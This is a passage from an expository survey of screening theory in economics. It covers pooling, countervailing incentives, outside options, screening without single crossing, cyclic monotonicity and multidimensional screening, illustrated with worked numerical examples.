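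If agents can misreport in both directions, the best menu pools types 1 and 2 at 2.5 units and earns the principal 14.25 on average. Type 2 does more than its efficient amount only because its task can't be smaller than type 1's. If agents can't fake ability, this constraint disappears, so the principal can cut type 2's task to 2 without changing anyone's rent and raise type 1's task. The best menu then sets tasks of 3, 2 and 5.5 with rewards of 9, 7 and 11.5, and earns her 14.42. Type 1 would prefer item 2, which would give it a payoff of 1, so the test that stops it from taking that item is now worth paying for.

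Krähmer and Strausz prove that the principal gains in this way whenever the standard solution gives some types more than their efficient task. Having efficient tasks out of order isn't enough. If type 2's work is worth 9x − x², the efficient tasks are 4.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The standard menu pools the first two types at 3.25 units, below the efficient amount for both, and the test again doesn't help the principal. Between these clear cases, they find examples with a continuum of types in which the two solutions coincide and others in which they differ. They also find gains when differences in types' outside options make upward conditions bind.

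### When the principal controls what agents know

So far the principal pools types because their virtual costs are out of order. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) describe a seller who pools buyers under every distribution, including those that need no ironing. The buyers don't know how much they value quality. The seller decides how much to tell them and posts a public menu of qualities and prices. The main application is an online platform that recommends products. The platform may know better than its customers which product suits them, but it charges everyone the same price for the same item.

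The running example has an equivalent version in which the agents don't know their own costs. They care only about the average cost, given what the principal has told them, since their payoff is linear in it. With three equally likely types, her best profit depends on what she reveals:

| What agents learn | Items offered | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Their exact type | 3 | 20.92 |
| Only whether they are type 1 | 2 | 21.38 |
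| Only whether they are type 3 | 2 | 22.84 |
| Nothing | 1 | 25 |

If the principal tells the agents nothing, each expects a cost of 2 per unit and accepts a task of 5 for a reward of 10. The agents break even on average and earn no rent because they have no private information. The total gain is 25, only slightly below the 25.17 from efficient tasks. An agent that turns out to be type 1 loses 5, so the principal has to hold it to the contract. Under ironing, by contrast, type 2 knows that it is more efficient than type 1 and earns a rent from the item they share.

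With a continuum of types, the same comparison rules out a continuous menu. Wherever a menu separates a whole range of types, the principal can do better by giving some of them coarser information about their costs. Suppose she tells agents whose costs lie in a short interval of width δ only that their cost is somewhere in it, and gives them all the same task. Each agent's task then differs from the one she prefers for it by an amount of order δ, so she loses an amount of order δ² per agent. The share of agents affected is of order δ, which makes the total loss of order δ³. But more efficient agents outside the interval now have less to gain from imitating those inside it, and the rent she saves on each of them is of order δ². For a short enough interval, the saving is larger than the loss.

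Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best menu has finitely many items, whatever the distribution of values. The number of different signals exceeds the number of items by at most one, and any extra signal goes to buyers who purchase nothing. The result holds for a broad class of production costs and for a seller with a fixed stock of goods, so it doesn't depend on savings from producing fewer varieties.

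When there are only finitely many values to begin with, full disclosure may be best, but not if the values are too varied. Bergemann and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which for equally likely values is the base-2 logarithm of their number. If the values are evenly spaced and their entropy exceeds log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, the seller must pool some of them. Pooling can also help below this threshold. In the example, three equally likely types have an entropy of only 1.58 bits, and the principal still gains by telling them nothing. Bergemann and colleagues also show that a single item is best for a seller who can produce any quality if the marginal cost of quality is convex and the distribution of values does not have heavy tails.

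## What if agents have different outside options?

If efficient agents can earn more elsewhere, it is no longer enough for the principal to check participation for type 1 alone. That shortcut relies on equal outside options, an assumption Laffont and Martimort call "debatable".

Let u_i be type i's outside option. The participation condition becomes

R_i − c_i x_i ≥ u_i, for every i.

Different outside options do not change the reward bounds, which concern only the choice between items. But the rewards must now satisfy both these bounds and n participation conditions, and a reward high enough to keep one type from leaving may attract another type to the same item.

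### How one raise leads to others

In the menu with costs 3, 2 and 1, tasks 1, 2 and 4, and rewards 3, 5 and 7, the types' payoffs are 0, 1 and 3. If type 3 can earn 4 elsewhere, the principal has to raise its reward to 8, but the rest of the menu stays the same. The reward now rises by 3 from item 2 to item 3, which is within the bounds of 2 and 4.

If type 3 can earn 6 elsewhere, its reward must be at least 10. At 10, its reward exceeds type 2's by 5, which is too much: type 2 would get 10 − 8 = 2 from item 3 and only 1 from its own item, so it would switch. To prevent this, the principal must raise type 2's reward to 6. Type 1 is then indifferent between its own item and item 2, so any further raise for type 3 must also go to every other type.

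| Type 3's outside option | Rewards | Payoffs of types 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 8 | 0, 1, 4 |
| 6 | 3, 6, 10 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 7 | 4, 7, 11 | 1, 3, 7 |

In the last two rows, the upward constraints bind and the downward ones are slack, the reverse of what happens with equal outside options.

For any rising list of tasks, the lowest payoff the principal can give type i is the largest of n numbers. One is u_i itself. Each type j below i contributes its outside option plus the rents on the way up:

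u_j + (c_j − c_{j+1})x_j + … + (c_{i−1} − c_i)x_{i−1}.

Each type j above i contributes its outside option minus the largest payoff differences that the upper bounds allow:

u_j − (c_i − c_{i+1})x_{i+1} − … − (c_{j−1} − c_j)x_j.

For instance, if type 3 can earn 6, it contributes 6 − 4 = 2 to the comparison for type 2 and 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 to the comparison for type 1.

The principal could also stop type 2 from choosing item 3 by making that item harder. If type 3 did 5 units for a reward of 11, it would still get 6, but type 2 would get only 1 from that item and so would not switch. She may therefore now want more work from efficient agents than she would if she knew their types.

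### Overstating costs and understating them

So far, agents have gained by overstating their costs. If low-cost agents have better outside options, an agent also has a reason to understate its cost, because a low-cost agent needs a higher payoff to stay. Lewis and Sappington (1989) named this conflict in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*. Their agent is a regulated firm whose fixed cost is high when its marginal cost is low. A fixed cost that the firm bears only if it takes part has the same effect on participation as an outside option of equal value.

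Which motive wins depends on how far apart the outside options are. Take two equally likely types with costs 3 and 2, and let the value of the work again be 12x − x². The efficient tasks are 4.5 and 5. Type 1's outside option is zero and type 2's is u. Laffont and Martimort's analysis of two types then gives five cases:

| Type 2's outside option u | Type 1's task | Type 2's task | Type 1's payoff | Type 2's payoff |
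|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 to 4.5 | u | 5 | 0 | u |
| 4.5 to 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | u |
| 5 to 5.5 | 4.5 | u | 0 | u |
| Above 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | u − 5.5 | u |

In the first row, type 2 already earns a rent of 4, so an outside option worth less than that has no effect. In the second row, the principal must give type 2 a rent above 4 whatever she does. She had reduced type 1's task only to limit that rent, so she can now reduce it by less.

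The third row has no distortion. Type 2's outside option is good enough that type 2 doesn't want type 1's item, but not so good that type 1 wants type 2's. The principal gets the efficient tasks and pays each type exactly what it could earn elsewhere, as she would if she could observe each agent's type. Caillaud (2017), in *Principal - Agent model under screening*, finds the same range of outside options for a seller with two kinds of buyer.

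In the last two rows, type 1 is the one that would misreport. One more unit in type 2's task costs type 2 an extra 2, which the principal pays, but it would cost type 1 an extra 3. Each unit the principal adds therefore makes item 2 worth 1 less to type 1. She adds work beyond the efficient 5 units until the loss on type 2 offsets the saving on type 1, at 5.5 units.

The rule of "no distortion at the top" holds only if the top type is defined carefully. Caillaud defines it as the type that would misreport if the principal offered every type its full-information item. By that definition, the costly agent is the top type in the last two rows, and its task is efficient. In insurance, the top type is the customer with the higher accident risk, because a low-risk customer loses less by going without a policy and so has the better outside option.

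Laffont and Martimort also describe a public firm that wants to cut staff. Efficient workers demand generous terms, which inefficient workers would like to claim too. In their main case, the firm makes those terms less tempting by keeping more of the efficient workers than it would if it knew each worker's costs.

### Letting the efficient agents go

If u keeps rising, the principal eventually stops hiring type 2. Above 5.5, each further unit of u raises the pay of both types, and her expected profit from employing both is 25.25 − u. If she posts only type 1's item, with a task of 4.5 and a reward of 13.5, type 2 declines it and she earns 20.25 from half the agents, or 10.125 on average. She therefore hires only type 1 once u exceeds 15.125, although employing type 2 would be efficient for any u up to 25.

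Here the principal leaves out the most efficient agents, whereas with equal outside options she left out the costliest. Laffont and Martimort discuss a similar result in a model of electricity pricing. Large customers can pay a fixed cost to bypass the network. If the network is not efficient enough, its operator lets them leave, because a tariff good enough to keep them would also attract small customers.

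The principal also can't treat leaving as an item on the menu. An item with no work and no pay is worth 0 to type 2, who would get u by leaving, and if she offered u for no work, everyone would take it. Nöldeke and Samuelson note that assuming full participation is harmless when some "no-trade" item is equivalent to exclusion, but this example has no such item.

### When participation binds in the middle

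With more than two types, the participation condition may bind for agents with intermediate costs. In Lewis and Sappington's main case, costs are continuous and the outside option is concave, falling at an increasing rate as cost rises. An agent's payoff from an incentive-compatible menu is convex in its cost, because its slope is −x(c) and the task x(c) falls as cost rises. As Krähmer and Strausz explain, a convex curve that never falls below a concave one can touch it only once. In the best menu, the curves touch at an interior cost, and all other agents earn more than their outside options.

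To see what this does to the tasks, let costs be uniform between 1 and 3, with the same value of work, 12x − x². Let the outside option be

u(c) = 5.2 − 5(c − 2) − 0.2(c − 2)²,

which is 10 for the most efficient agent, 5.2 for the one in the middle and 0 for the costliest. Participation binds at a cost of 2. Agents with lower costs are tempted to overstate them, so the principal would like to cut their tasks to 6.5 − c. Agents with higher costs are tempted to understate them, so she would like to raise their tasks to 7.5 − c. But at a cost of 2 the task would then jump from 4.5 up to 5.5 as costs rise, and tasks have to fall with cost. She has to pool everyone with a cost between 1.5 and 2.5 at 5 units.

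The next table shows this menu beside the best menu for a convex outside option with the same values at the two ends.

| Cost | Efficient task | Concave outside option | Payoff | Task | Convex outside option | Payoff | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 10.325 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 7.65 | 7.7 | 5 | 7.125 | 7.125 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
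| 2.5 | 4.75 | 2.65 | 2.7 | 5 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.325 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the concave case, agents with costs between 1 and 2 do less than the efficient amount, and those between 2 and 3 do more. The pool is half of all agents, although the distribution of costs is as regular as it could be. (If a test stopped agents from understating their costs, the principal could hold everyone with a cost above 2 to its outside option.)

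The principal can offer the concave menu as a standard job of 5 units for 15.2 and let agents adjust it. She pays at most 1.5 for an extra unit but deducts at least 2.5 for a missing one, so agents with intermediate costs keep the standard job. Nöldeke and Samuelson's method of choosing who does each unit also works here if she starts from the standard job. For each unit above 5, she decides which low-cost agents should add it, and for each unit below 5, she decides which high-cost agents may drop it. Both calculations give the tasks in the table without ironing.

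Countervailing incentives don't always lead to pooling. Laffont and Martimort write that Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, in *On Countervailing Incentives* (1995), traced pooling to the concave shape that Lewis and Sappington had assumed for the outside option, and showed that a convex shape allows a menu that separates every type. In the convex half of the table, every agent does a different task and gets exactly its outside option. Under the efficient tasks, the middle agent would have received 4.75, which is 0.25 more than it needs. To avoid paying that extra 0.25, the principal gives low-cost agents more than the efficient amount of work and high-cost agents less, the reverse of the concave case.

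### Jullien's conditions

Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, treats outside options of general shape, and finds that agents in the interior of the range may earn no rent or be excluded. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, set out conditions of the same form as his main theorem. For a principal who buys work, let F(c) be the share of agents with a cost of at most c, and f(c) the density. If the tasks fall with cost and every agent takes part, the menu is the best one if and only if there is a function γ(c) with three properties:

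1. γ never falls as c rises, and goes from 0 to 1 over the range of costs.
2. γ rises only at costs where the agent's payoff equals its outside option.
3. At almost every cost, V′(x(c)) = c + [F(c) − γ(c)]/f(c).

Jullien's version assumes that the surplus function is twice continuously differentiable and that, for every fixed γ between 0 and 1, the virtual surplus is strictly quasi-concave, meaning it has a single peak. The best task then varies continuously with cost. Martimort and Stole drop the smoothness requirement, so they can cover cases such as a seller who has to add capacity in discrete blocks.

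γ(c) measures how much the participation conditions of agents with costs up to c constrain the principal. If only the costliest agent's condition binds, γ is 0 at every cost below the highest, and the third property gives the usual virtual cost, c + F/f. If only the most efficient agent's condition binds, γ is 1 at every cost, virtual cost is c − (1 − F)/f, and every task except the costliest agent's is above the efficient level. In general, an agent does more work than is efficient where γ is above F and less where γ is below it.

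In the convex example, γ jumps to 1/2 at a cost of 1 and to 1 at a cost of 3. The third property then gives x(c) = 7 − c, which produces the tasks in the table. In the concave example, γ jumps from 0 to 1 at a cost of 2. The third property then gives tasks that are out of order, so the principal has to replace the property with an average within the pool, as she did when she ironed virtual costs.

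These conditions make it easy to verify a menu but harder to find one. With equal outside options, the principal knows each type's virtual cost before she chooses any tasks. With different outside options, virtual cost depends on γ, γ depends on where participation binds, and where participation binds depends on the tasks. Nöldeke and Samuelson credit Jullien with stressing this circularity.

### When the principal cannot see the outside option

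So far an agent's cost has determined its outside option. Suppose instead that the outside option is random and known to the agent but not the principal. If G(U) is the probability that the outside option is at most U, type i takes part with probability G(U_i). Each increase in the reward then brings in a few more agents, rather than only helping to satisfy a participation condition.

The outside option is then a second private characteristic, but one that affects only whether the agent takes part. Rochet and Stole describe models in which one characteristic enters the payoff additively, as it does here, as a tractable class within multidimensional screening. Laffont and Martimort credit them with a complete analysis for a continuum of types, and themselves solve a two-type case in which outside options vary so little that the efficient type always takes part. Type 1's task then satisfies

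V′(x_1) = c_1 + (c_1 − c_2) p_2/(p_1 G(U_1)).

This is the usual formula with p_1 replaced by p_1 G(U_1), the probability that the agent is type 1 and participates. The distortion is therefore larger than usual, just as it is when type 1 is rare, and it returns to its usual size as the randomness in outside options disappears.

Suppose the two types again have costs 3 and 2, and each agent's outside option is uniform between −5 and 5. Type 1's task is then 3.82, compared with 4 if the outside option were zero for certain. Type 1 agents get a payoff of 2.40, so 74% of them join, while type 2 agents get 6.22 and always join. The principal could attract more type 1 agents, each worth 17.4 to her, by raising their payoff. She stops at 2.40 because she would have to give the same raise to the type 1 agents who join anyway and to every type 2 agent.

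The larger distortion depends on type 2 always joining. Suppose instead that both types' outside options are uniform between 0 and 30. The principal then does best by offering payoffs of 9.11 to type 1 and 13.50 to type 2, and 30% of type 1 agents and 45% of type 2 agents join. Type 1's task is 4.39, much closer to the efficient level of 4.5 than the usual task of 4 is. The principal has less reason to hold down type 2's rent because it now helps her recruit. Raising type 2's payoff by one unit costs her an average of 0.45 per type 2 agent, but she recovers 0.38 of that from the extra agents who join.

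## What happens when types cannot be put in a single order?

If no ranking of the types satisfies single crossing, the principal can no longer rely on checking only neighbouring types. Even if tasks and rewards both rise along the menu and every type prefers its own item to its neighbours' items, some type may still prefer an item further away.

Take three types with the following costs for tasks of 1, 2 and 3 units.

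| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Extra cost of the second unit | Extra cost of the third unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Type 3 has the highest cost of any type for the second unit and the lowest for the third, so no numbering of these types satisfies single crossing. Suppose the principal assigns task 1 to type 1, task 2 to type 2 and task 3 to type 3, and pays rewards of 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

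| | Item 1: task 1, reward 2 | Item 2: task 2, reward 3 | Item 3: task 3, reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four adjacent constraints and all three participation conditions hold. But type 3 prefers item 1, which gives it 2, to its own item, which gives it nothing. The earlier proof that checking adjacent constraints is enough assumed that a higher type never needs more extra pay for a step than a lower type does. Here type 2 will do the second unit for an extra reward of 1, while type 3 would need 3.

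Costs can cross like this when agents differ in more than one kind of efficiency. Schottmüller (2011), in *Adverse Selection Without Single Crossing*, describes firms whose costs have two parts. The cost of energy and unskilled labour is constant per unit of output, while skilled labour becomes harder to find as output grows. A firm that is good at saving on the first part may be bad at saving on the second. His cost function is θx + x²/θ, so marginal cost is θ + 2x/θ, which rises with θ at low output and falls at high output. The next table shows how much three such firms produce if the principal pays a flat rate per unit.

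| Pay per unit | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 2 |

A flat rate is always incentive compatible because each firm picks the output it likes best. The firm with θ = 2 produces the least at a rate of 2.5 and the most at a rate of 4, while the middle firm produces the most at a rate of 3. So without single crossing, tasks need not rise with type in an incentive-compatible menu. Schottmüller finds the same pattern in published cost estimates for American savings and loan associations, where one of two technologies has the lower marginal cost at low output and the higher marginal cost at high output.

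### A test that needs no order

A test called cyclic monotonicity can replace monotonicity. Some set of rewards makes a list of tasks incentive compatible if and only if no group of types could lower its total cost by passing its tasks around in a circle. In *Convex Choice*, Kartik and Kleiner (2025) credit this test to a 1987 paper by Jean-Charles Rochet.

To see why, draw each type as a point and draw an arrow from every type i to every other type j. Give the arrow the length

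ℓ(i, j) = C(x_j, i) − C(x_i, i),

which is how much more type j's task would cost type i than its own does. The length can be negative. Type i stays with its own item if

R_j − R_i ≤ ℓ(i, j).

Adding these inequalities along the arrows of any cycle cancels the rewards, because each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total length of the cycle therefore can't be negative, so the test is necessary.

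Having no cycle of negative length is also sufficient. In that case, we can pick R_1 and set every other reward R_j equal to R_1 plus the length of the shortest route from type 1 to type j. A shortest route exists because going around a cycle never makes a route shorter. The shortest route to j can't be longer than the shortest route to i followed by the arrow from i to j, so R_j ≤ R_i + ℓ(i, j), which is the condition that keeps type i from taking item j.

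With three types there are five cycles to check.

| Exchange of tasks | Total cost before | Total cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 2 swap | 3 | 4 |
| Types 2 and 3 swap | 6 | 7 |
| Types 1 and 3 swap | 5 | 5 |
| 1 takes 2's task, 2 takes 3's, 3 takes 1's | 7 | 7 |
| 1 takes 3's task, 3 takes 2's, 2 takes 1's | 7 | 9 |

No exchange lowers the total, so the tasks are fine and the problem was in the rewards. The shortest routes from type 1 have lengths 2 and 4, and the lowest reward that type 1 accepts is 1, so the rewards are 1, 3 and 5. Type 1 then gets 0 from every item. Type 2 gets 1 from its own item and no more from any other. Type 3 gets 1 from its own item, 1 from item 1 and 0 from item 2. The principal cannot choose different steps between the rewards, because type 3 needs at least 4 more for item 3 than for item 1, while types 1 and 2 each allow a step of at most 2.

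Tasks can pass every pairwise check and still have no rewards that support them. If type 1's cost of task 2 falls from 3 to 2.5 and the other costs stay the same, none of the three swaps lowers total cost. But the total falls from 7 to 6.5 if type 1 takes type 2's task, type 2 takes type 3's and type 3 takes type 1's. The reward can now rise by at most 1.5 from item 1 to item 2 and by at most 2 from item 2 to item 3. That allows a total rise of 3.5, but type 3 needs a rise of at least 4 to choose item 3 over item 1. No rewards therefore support these tasks, although the principal could separate any two of the types if the third were absent.

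Under single crossing, pairs are enough. If no swap lowers total cost, the tasks rise with type, as an earlier section showed. Take any cycle in such a list, let k be the highest type in it, and suppose the arrows run from i to k and then from k to j. Skipping k and going straight from i to j shortens the cycle by

[C(x_k, i) − C(x_j, i)] − [C(x_k, k) − C(x_j, k)].

The first bracket is type i's extra cost of moving up from task x_j to task x_k, and the second is type k's. The higher type's extra cost is no larger, so the difference is never negative, and removing k never lengthens the cycle. Repeatedly removing the highest remaining type eventually leaves one type, whose arrow leads back to itself and has length zero, so the original cycle can't have had negative length.

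In the example, this step fails as soon as we try to remove type 3, because moving from task 1 to task 3 raises type 3's cost by 4 but type 2's by only 3.

Tian and Hu extend the cycle test to payoffs that are not linear in money. They also prove that single crossing is necessary and sufficient for what they call strong implementation of every monotone list. When payoffs are linear in money, a single swap is enough to prove a simple version of the necessity. If some increase in the task costs a higher type more than a lower one, a list that gives only the higher type the larger task is monotone but fails the test.

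Efficient tasks always pass the test if a unit of work is worth the same whoever does it. Exchanging tasks between types leaves the total value of the work unchanged, so if it lowered the total cost, the original tasks would not have been efficient. The principal's tasks can therefore fail the test only when she moves away from the efficient ones to save on rents.

### The best menu when costs cross

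Under single crossing with equal outside options, the principal never asks for more than the efficient amount of work, but she may when costs cross. Suppose type 1 has a cost of 3 per unit, while type 2 works quickly at first but tires early, with a cost of 1 per unit for the first three units and 4 per unit after that. The two types are equally likely, and x units of work are worth 12x − x² to the principal. The efficient tasks are 4.5 units for type 1 and 4 for type 2.

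Type 2 has the lower total cost for any task below 9 units, so it would earn a rent by taking type 1's item. If that item requires x units, with x at least 3, the rent is 3x − (4x − 9) = 9 − x, which falls as the task grows. The principal does best by assigning type 1 a task of 5 units for a reward of 15 and type 2 a task of 4 units for a reward of 11. Type 1 does half a unit more than its efficient amount because this makes its item less attractive to type 2. The principal earns 20.5 on average, compared with 20.375 from the efficient tasks at the lowest rewards that implement them.

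With three types, a constraint between distant types can bind. Schottmüller illustrates this with an airline. Leisure travellers value quality least. Business travellers value the first units of quality most, perhaps for legroom and internet access, but they value further units less than luxury travellers do. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 4 to a leisure traveller and 6 to a luxury traveller, while a business traveller values each of the first four units at 8 and each later unit at 5. Suppose also that quality q costs the airline q²/2 and that 80% of travellers are leisure travellers, 10% are business travellers and 10% are luxury travellers.

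| | Economy | Business class | First class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient quality | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best menu if the airline checks only neighbours | quality 3, price 12 | quality 4, price 20 | quality 6, price 32 |
| Best menu that works | quality 3.25, price 13 | quality 5, price 24 | quality 6, price 29.5 |

In the middle row, a luxury traveller gains 4 from first class but 6 from economy. The price gap between economy and business class reflects how much business travellers want the first units of quality, and is too large for luxury travellers. To keep luxury travellers in first class, the airline lowers the first-class fare and makes economy slightly better. Luxury travellers then strictly prefer first class to business class, so the airline no longer has reason to hold down business-class quality.

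Schottmüller's main model has a continuum of types, and the order of their marginal costs reverses once. He studies menus in which tasks rise with type and each type has a lower marginal cost than the types below it at the task it does. The reversed region still matters because a high type compares costs there when it considers a much smaller task. In these menus, incentive constraints between distant types can bind only downward, where a higher type considers a lower type's task.

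To satisfy a distant constraint, the principal has to raise the tasks of the types in between. Paying the tempted type more isn't enough, because with a continuum of types those tasks fix the payoff difference. Schottmüller proves that tasks in a monotone solution are never below those that the usual formula gives, and they can exceed the efficient level. If the most efficient type is tempted by the item of the least efficient one, this can raise every task in the menu, including the top one, in which case the rule of no distortion at the top fails.

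Schottmüller's first-order condition has the same form as Jullien's for agents with different outside options. Jullien's multiplier moves in only one direction across types, but Schottmüller's measures the value of the distant constraints that span a type, so it rises where such constraints begin and falls where they end.

The published version, *Adverse selection without single crossing* (2015), goes further and concludes that every type's task can be above the efficient level. But Araujo, Vieira and Parra (2022), in *Adverse selection without single crossing*, show that its solutions to three worked examples are not optimal by constructing, for each example, a monotone menu that allows pooling and earns the principal more. They trace the mistake to one of the properties listed in the main theorem and also reject the published conditions for tasks to rise strictly. The task levels in those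 examples are therefore unreliable, but the reason for raising tasks does not depend on them, as the two-type example above confirms.

*Adverse selection problems without the Spence-Mirrlees condition* (Araujo and Moreira, 2010) studies the other main possibility, in which tasks rise and then fall with type. At the flat rate of 3 per unit, for example, the firms at both ends produced 1 unit and the middle firm produced more. Two distant types then share an item that the types between them don't take, which economists call discrete pooling. On a smooth pay schedule, both types must have the same marginal cost at the shared task, so discrete pooling can happen only if marginal costs cross. According to Schottmüller, distant constraints in these solutions bind only between types that share an item.

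### Several private characteristics

Many agents have more than one private characteristic. Rochet and Stole observe that even a regulated firm naturally has two, its fixed cost and its marginal cost. Types that differ in two characteristics usually have no single order, but they do if the characteristics affect choices only through their ratio, which can happen even when effort is hidden.

Suppose an agent can do two jobs, A and B, each at a cost of 1 or 2 per unit. The type with high costs in both jobs, (2, 2), has an item that requires x units of A and y units of B and leaves it with a payoff of zero. Type (1, 2) would gain x by taking that item, and type (2, 1) would gain y. Suppose the principal gives these two types payoffs no higher than x and y, respectively.

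Type (1, 1) can now gain by taking the item of any of the other three types. The item of type (2, 2) is worth x + y to it. The item of type (1, 2) is worth x + y′, where y′ is the amount of job B in that item, and the item of type (2, 1) is worth x′ + y, where x′ is the amount of job A in that item. If the principal gives each specialist less of its weaker job than she gives the costliest type, the constraint between (1, 1) and (2, 2) binds. If she gives a specialist more, the constraint between (1, 1) and a specialist binds. The best tasks and the binding constraint therefore depend on each other.

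With a continuum of types, there are infinitely many possibilities. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, explain that we can compute a type's rent along any path that leads to it from a type without a rent. On a line there is only one such path, so the principal could calculate a virtual cost for each type in advance. In two dimensions she can't, because she doesn't know in which direction the constraints bind. Many task assignments also have no supporting rewards, because a type's rent must be the same along every path.

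Rochet and Choné consider a seller whose product has several qualities, with buyers who value each quality differently. A buyer with values t_1 and t_2 gets t_1 q_1 + t_2 q_2 − p from buying qualities q_1 and q_2 at price p. Another form of Rochet's 1987 result applies to such linear payoffs. The buyers' rents must be a convex function of their values, and its slopes in t_1 and t_2 are the qualities q_1 and q_2 that each buyer gets.

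They find that pooling is normal in this setting, even when the types are spread very evenly, because participation conflicts with incentive compatibility. Suppose the seller wants to leave no gain to buyers with values (1, 2) and (2, 1), but some gain to the buyer halfway between them. Payoffs are linear in the values, so the middle buyer's gain from any product is the average of the other two buyers' gains. Any product that gives the middle buyer a gain therefore also gives one to at least one of the others. If the seller ignores this restriction, the set of buyers with no gain usually has a boundary that curves the wrong way. She has to straighten the boundary, which means giving different buyers the same product.

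In their main example, the values for both qualities are uniform between a and a + 1, and a product costs half the sum of its squared qualities. With a = 1, serving everyone would be efficient, but the seller excludes the roughly 7.5% of buyers whose two values add up to less than 2.39. To see why, suppose she serves everyone and then raises all prices by a small amount ε. She gains ε on almost every sale and loses only the buyers whose surplus was below ε. These buyers fill a triangle in one corner of the square with an area of order ε², so a small enough increase raises her profit. If types varied along only one dimension, she would lose a larger share of buyers, of order ε.

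The seller pools buyers just above the excluded group according to the sum of their values. For example, a buyer with values of 1 and 1.6 gets the same product as one with values of 1.6 and 1, and that product has equal amounts of both qualities. Buyers with high values for both qualities each get a product of their own. In Rochet and Choné's solution, this group begins where the two values add up to 2.82.

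McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"*, prove that the boundary can't be straight. Their argument concerns buyers whose value for the first quality is close to 1. Where the straight boundary meets this edge of the square, buyers value the second quality at 1.82 and get 1 unit of it. At the top edge, where they value it at 2, they must get 2 units. The amount would have to rise by 1 unit while the value rises by only 0.18, but the equations for this region limit the rate of increase to 3, which allows a rise of about 0.55. McCann and Zhang resolve the contradiction by adding a market segment on each side of the diagonal, in which buyers on the same line get the same product and the angle of the lines changes gradually. They accept Rochet and Choné's general characterisation of the best menu. The error was in applying it to the square, which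 shows how hard even the most regular two-dimensional example is to solve.

### When local checks are still enough

With many types spread over a region, the principal may still be able to verify a menu by checking only whether any type wants to imitate a nearby one. Carroll represents each type by the list of its payoffs from every possible outcome. If the set of types is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its types, then every menu that satisfies these local constraints is fully incentive compatible. As before, the constraints must hold in both directions, so that neither of two nearby types wants to imitate the other.

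Carroll's proof works along the straight line between two types. On that line, the payoff difference between any two items changes at a constant rate, so its sign changes at most once, as under single crossing. Carroll divides the line into short pieces, applies the local constraints to each piece and combines them, much as the earlier proof combined the steps between neighbours.

The three types with crossing costs are not a convex set, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose we add all the weighted averages of types 1 and 3 and keep the rewards at 2, 3 and 4. Every type on the line between them prefers item 1. Since type 1 gets item 1 and type 3 gets item 3, the assigned item must change from item 1 somewhere along the line, and a local constraint fails at that point. With only the original three types, no type is at that point, so no local constraint fails. Carroll also proves that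 local constraints are not sufficient when the set of types is far enough from convex.

Kartik and Kleiner take a convex set of types as given and ask for which payoffs local checks are enough. Their condition, convex choice, requires that the types who strictly prefer a given item from any menu form a convex set. It holds for an agent with private costs for two jobs, because the types that prefer one item to another lie on one side of a straight line. It fails if types inside a circle prefer one item and types outside it prefer another, because two types on opposite sides of the circle prefer the second item while types between them prefer the first.

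Apart from a technical condition on indifference, convex choice holds exactly when the local constraints along the line between any two types imply the constraint between those two types. Convex choice also makes the test on pairs sufficient if payoffs are continuous in type and the list contains finitely many different tasks, so supporting rewards exist whenever no swap between two types lowers total cost. But convex choice is restrictive when menus can include lotteries. Under some regularity conditions, the types must then either have what amounts to a single characteristic or have payoffs that are linear in their characteristics, up to a term that all types share.

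With these results, the principal knows which deviations to check, but she still has to find the best menu. Calagua (2018), in *Reducing incentive constraints in bidimensional screening*, reduces the computation this takes when agents have two private characteristics and the menu varies only one quantity. He ranks one type below another if it values an additional unit less at every quantity. This leaves many pairs unranked, but under some technical assumptions it is enough to check each type against types on part of the boundary of the type space. On a grid with n values for each characteristic, the number of incentive constraints falls from n⁴ − n² (159,600 when n = 20) to the order of n³. The shortened list can miss some violations because the grid is coarse, but Calagua proves that they shrink to zero as the grid gets finer.

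Calagua applies the method to a regulated monopolist with private information about both its costs and the demand for its product. Lewis and Sappington published a solution in 1988, but Mark Armstrong later showed that it was wrong. Armstrong conjectured that the regulator should exclude some firms, as in the case of the seller with two qualities, but Calagua's numerical solution suggests that the regulator should not exclude any.

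### Simpler menus in a complicated world

A principal with several instruments may do best to ignore most of them. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2025) studies a principal who can attach ordeals to her items, such as a long wait or a pointless test. Ordeals destroy value, so she could use them only to separate types.

In the earlier example, two equally likely types have costs of 3 and 2 per unit. Under the best ordinary menu, type 1 does 4 units for 12, and type 2 earns a rent of 4. Suppose the principal adds a test to item 1 that costs type 1 the equivalent of 1 and type 2 the equivalent of 3. She has to raise the reward to 13, but type 2 would get only 13 − 8 − 3 = 2 from this item, so she can cut its rent from 4 to 2. She gains 0.5 on average. If the test instead costs type 1 the equivalent of 3 and type 2 the equivalent of 1, she has to pay 15 for item 1, and type 2's rent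 rises to 6.

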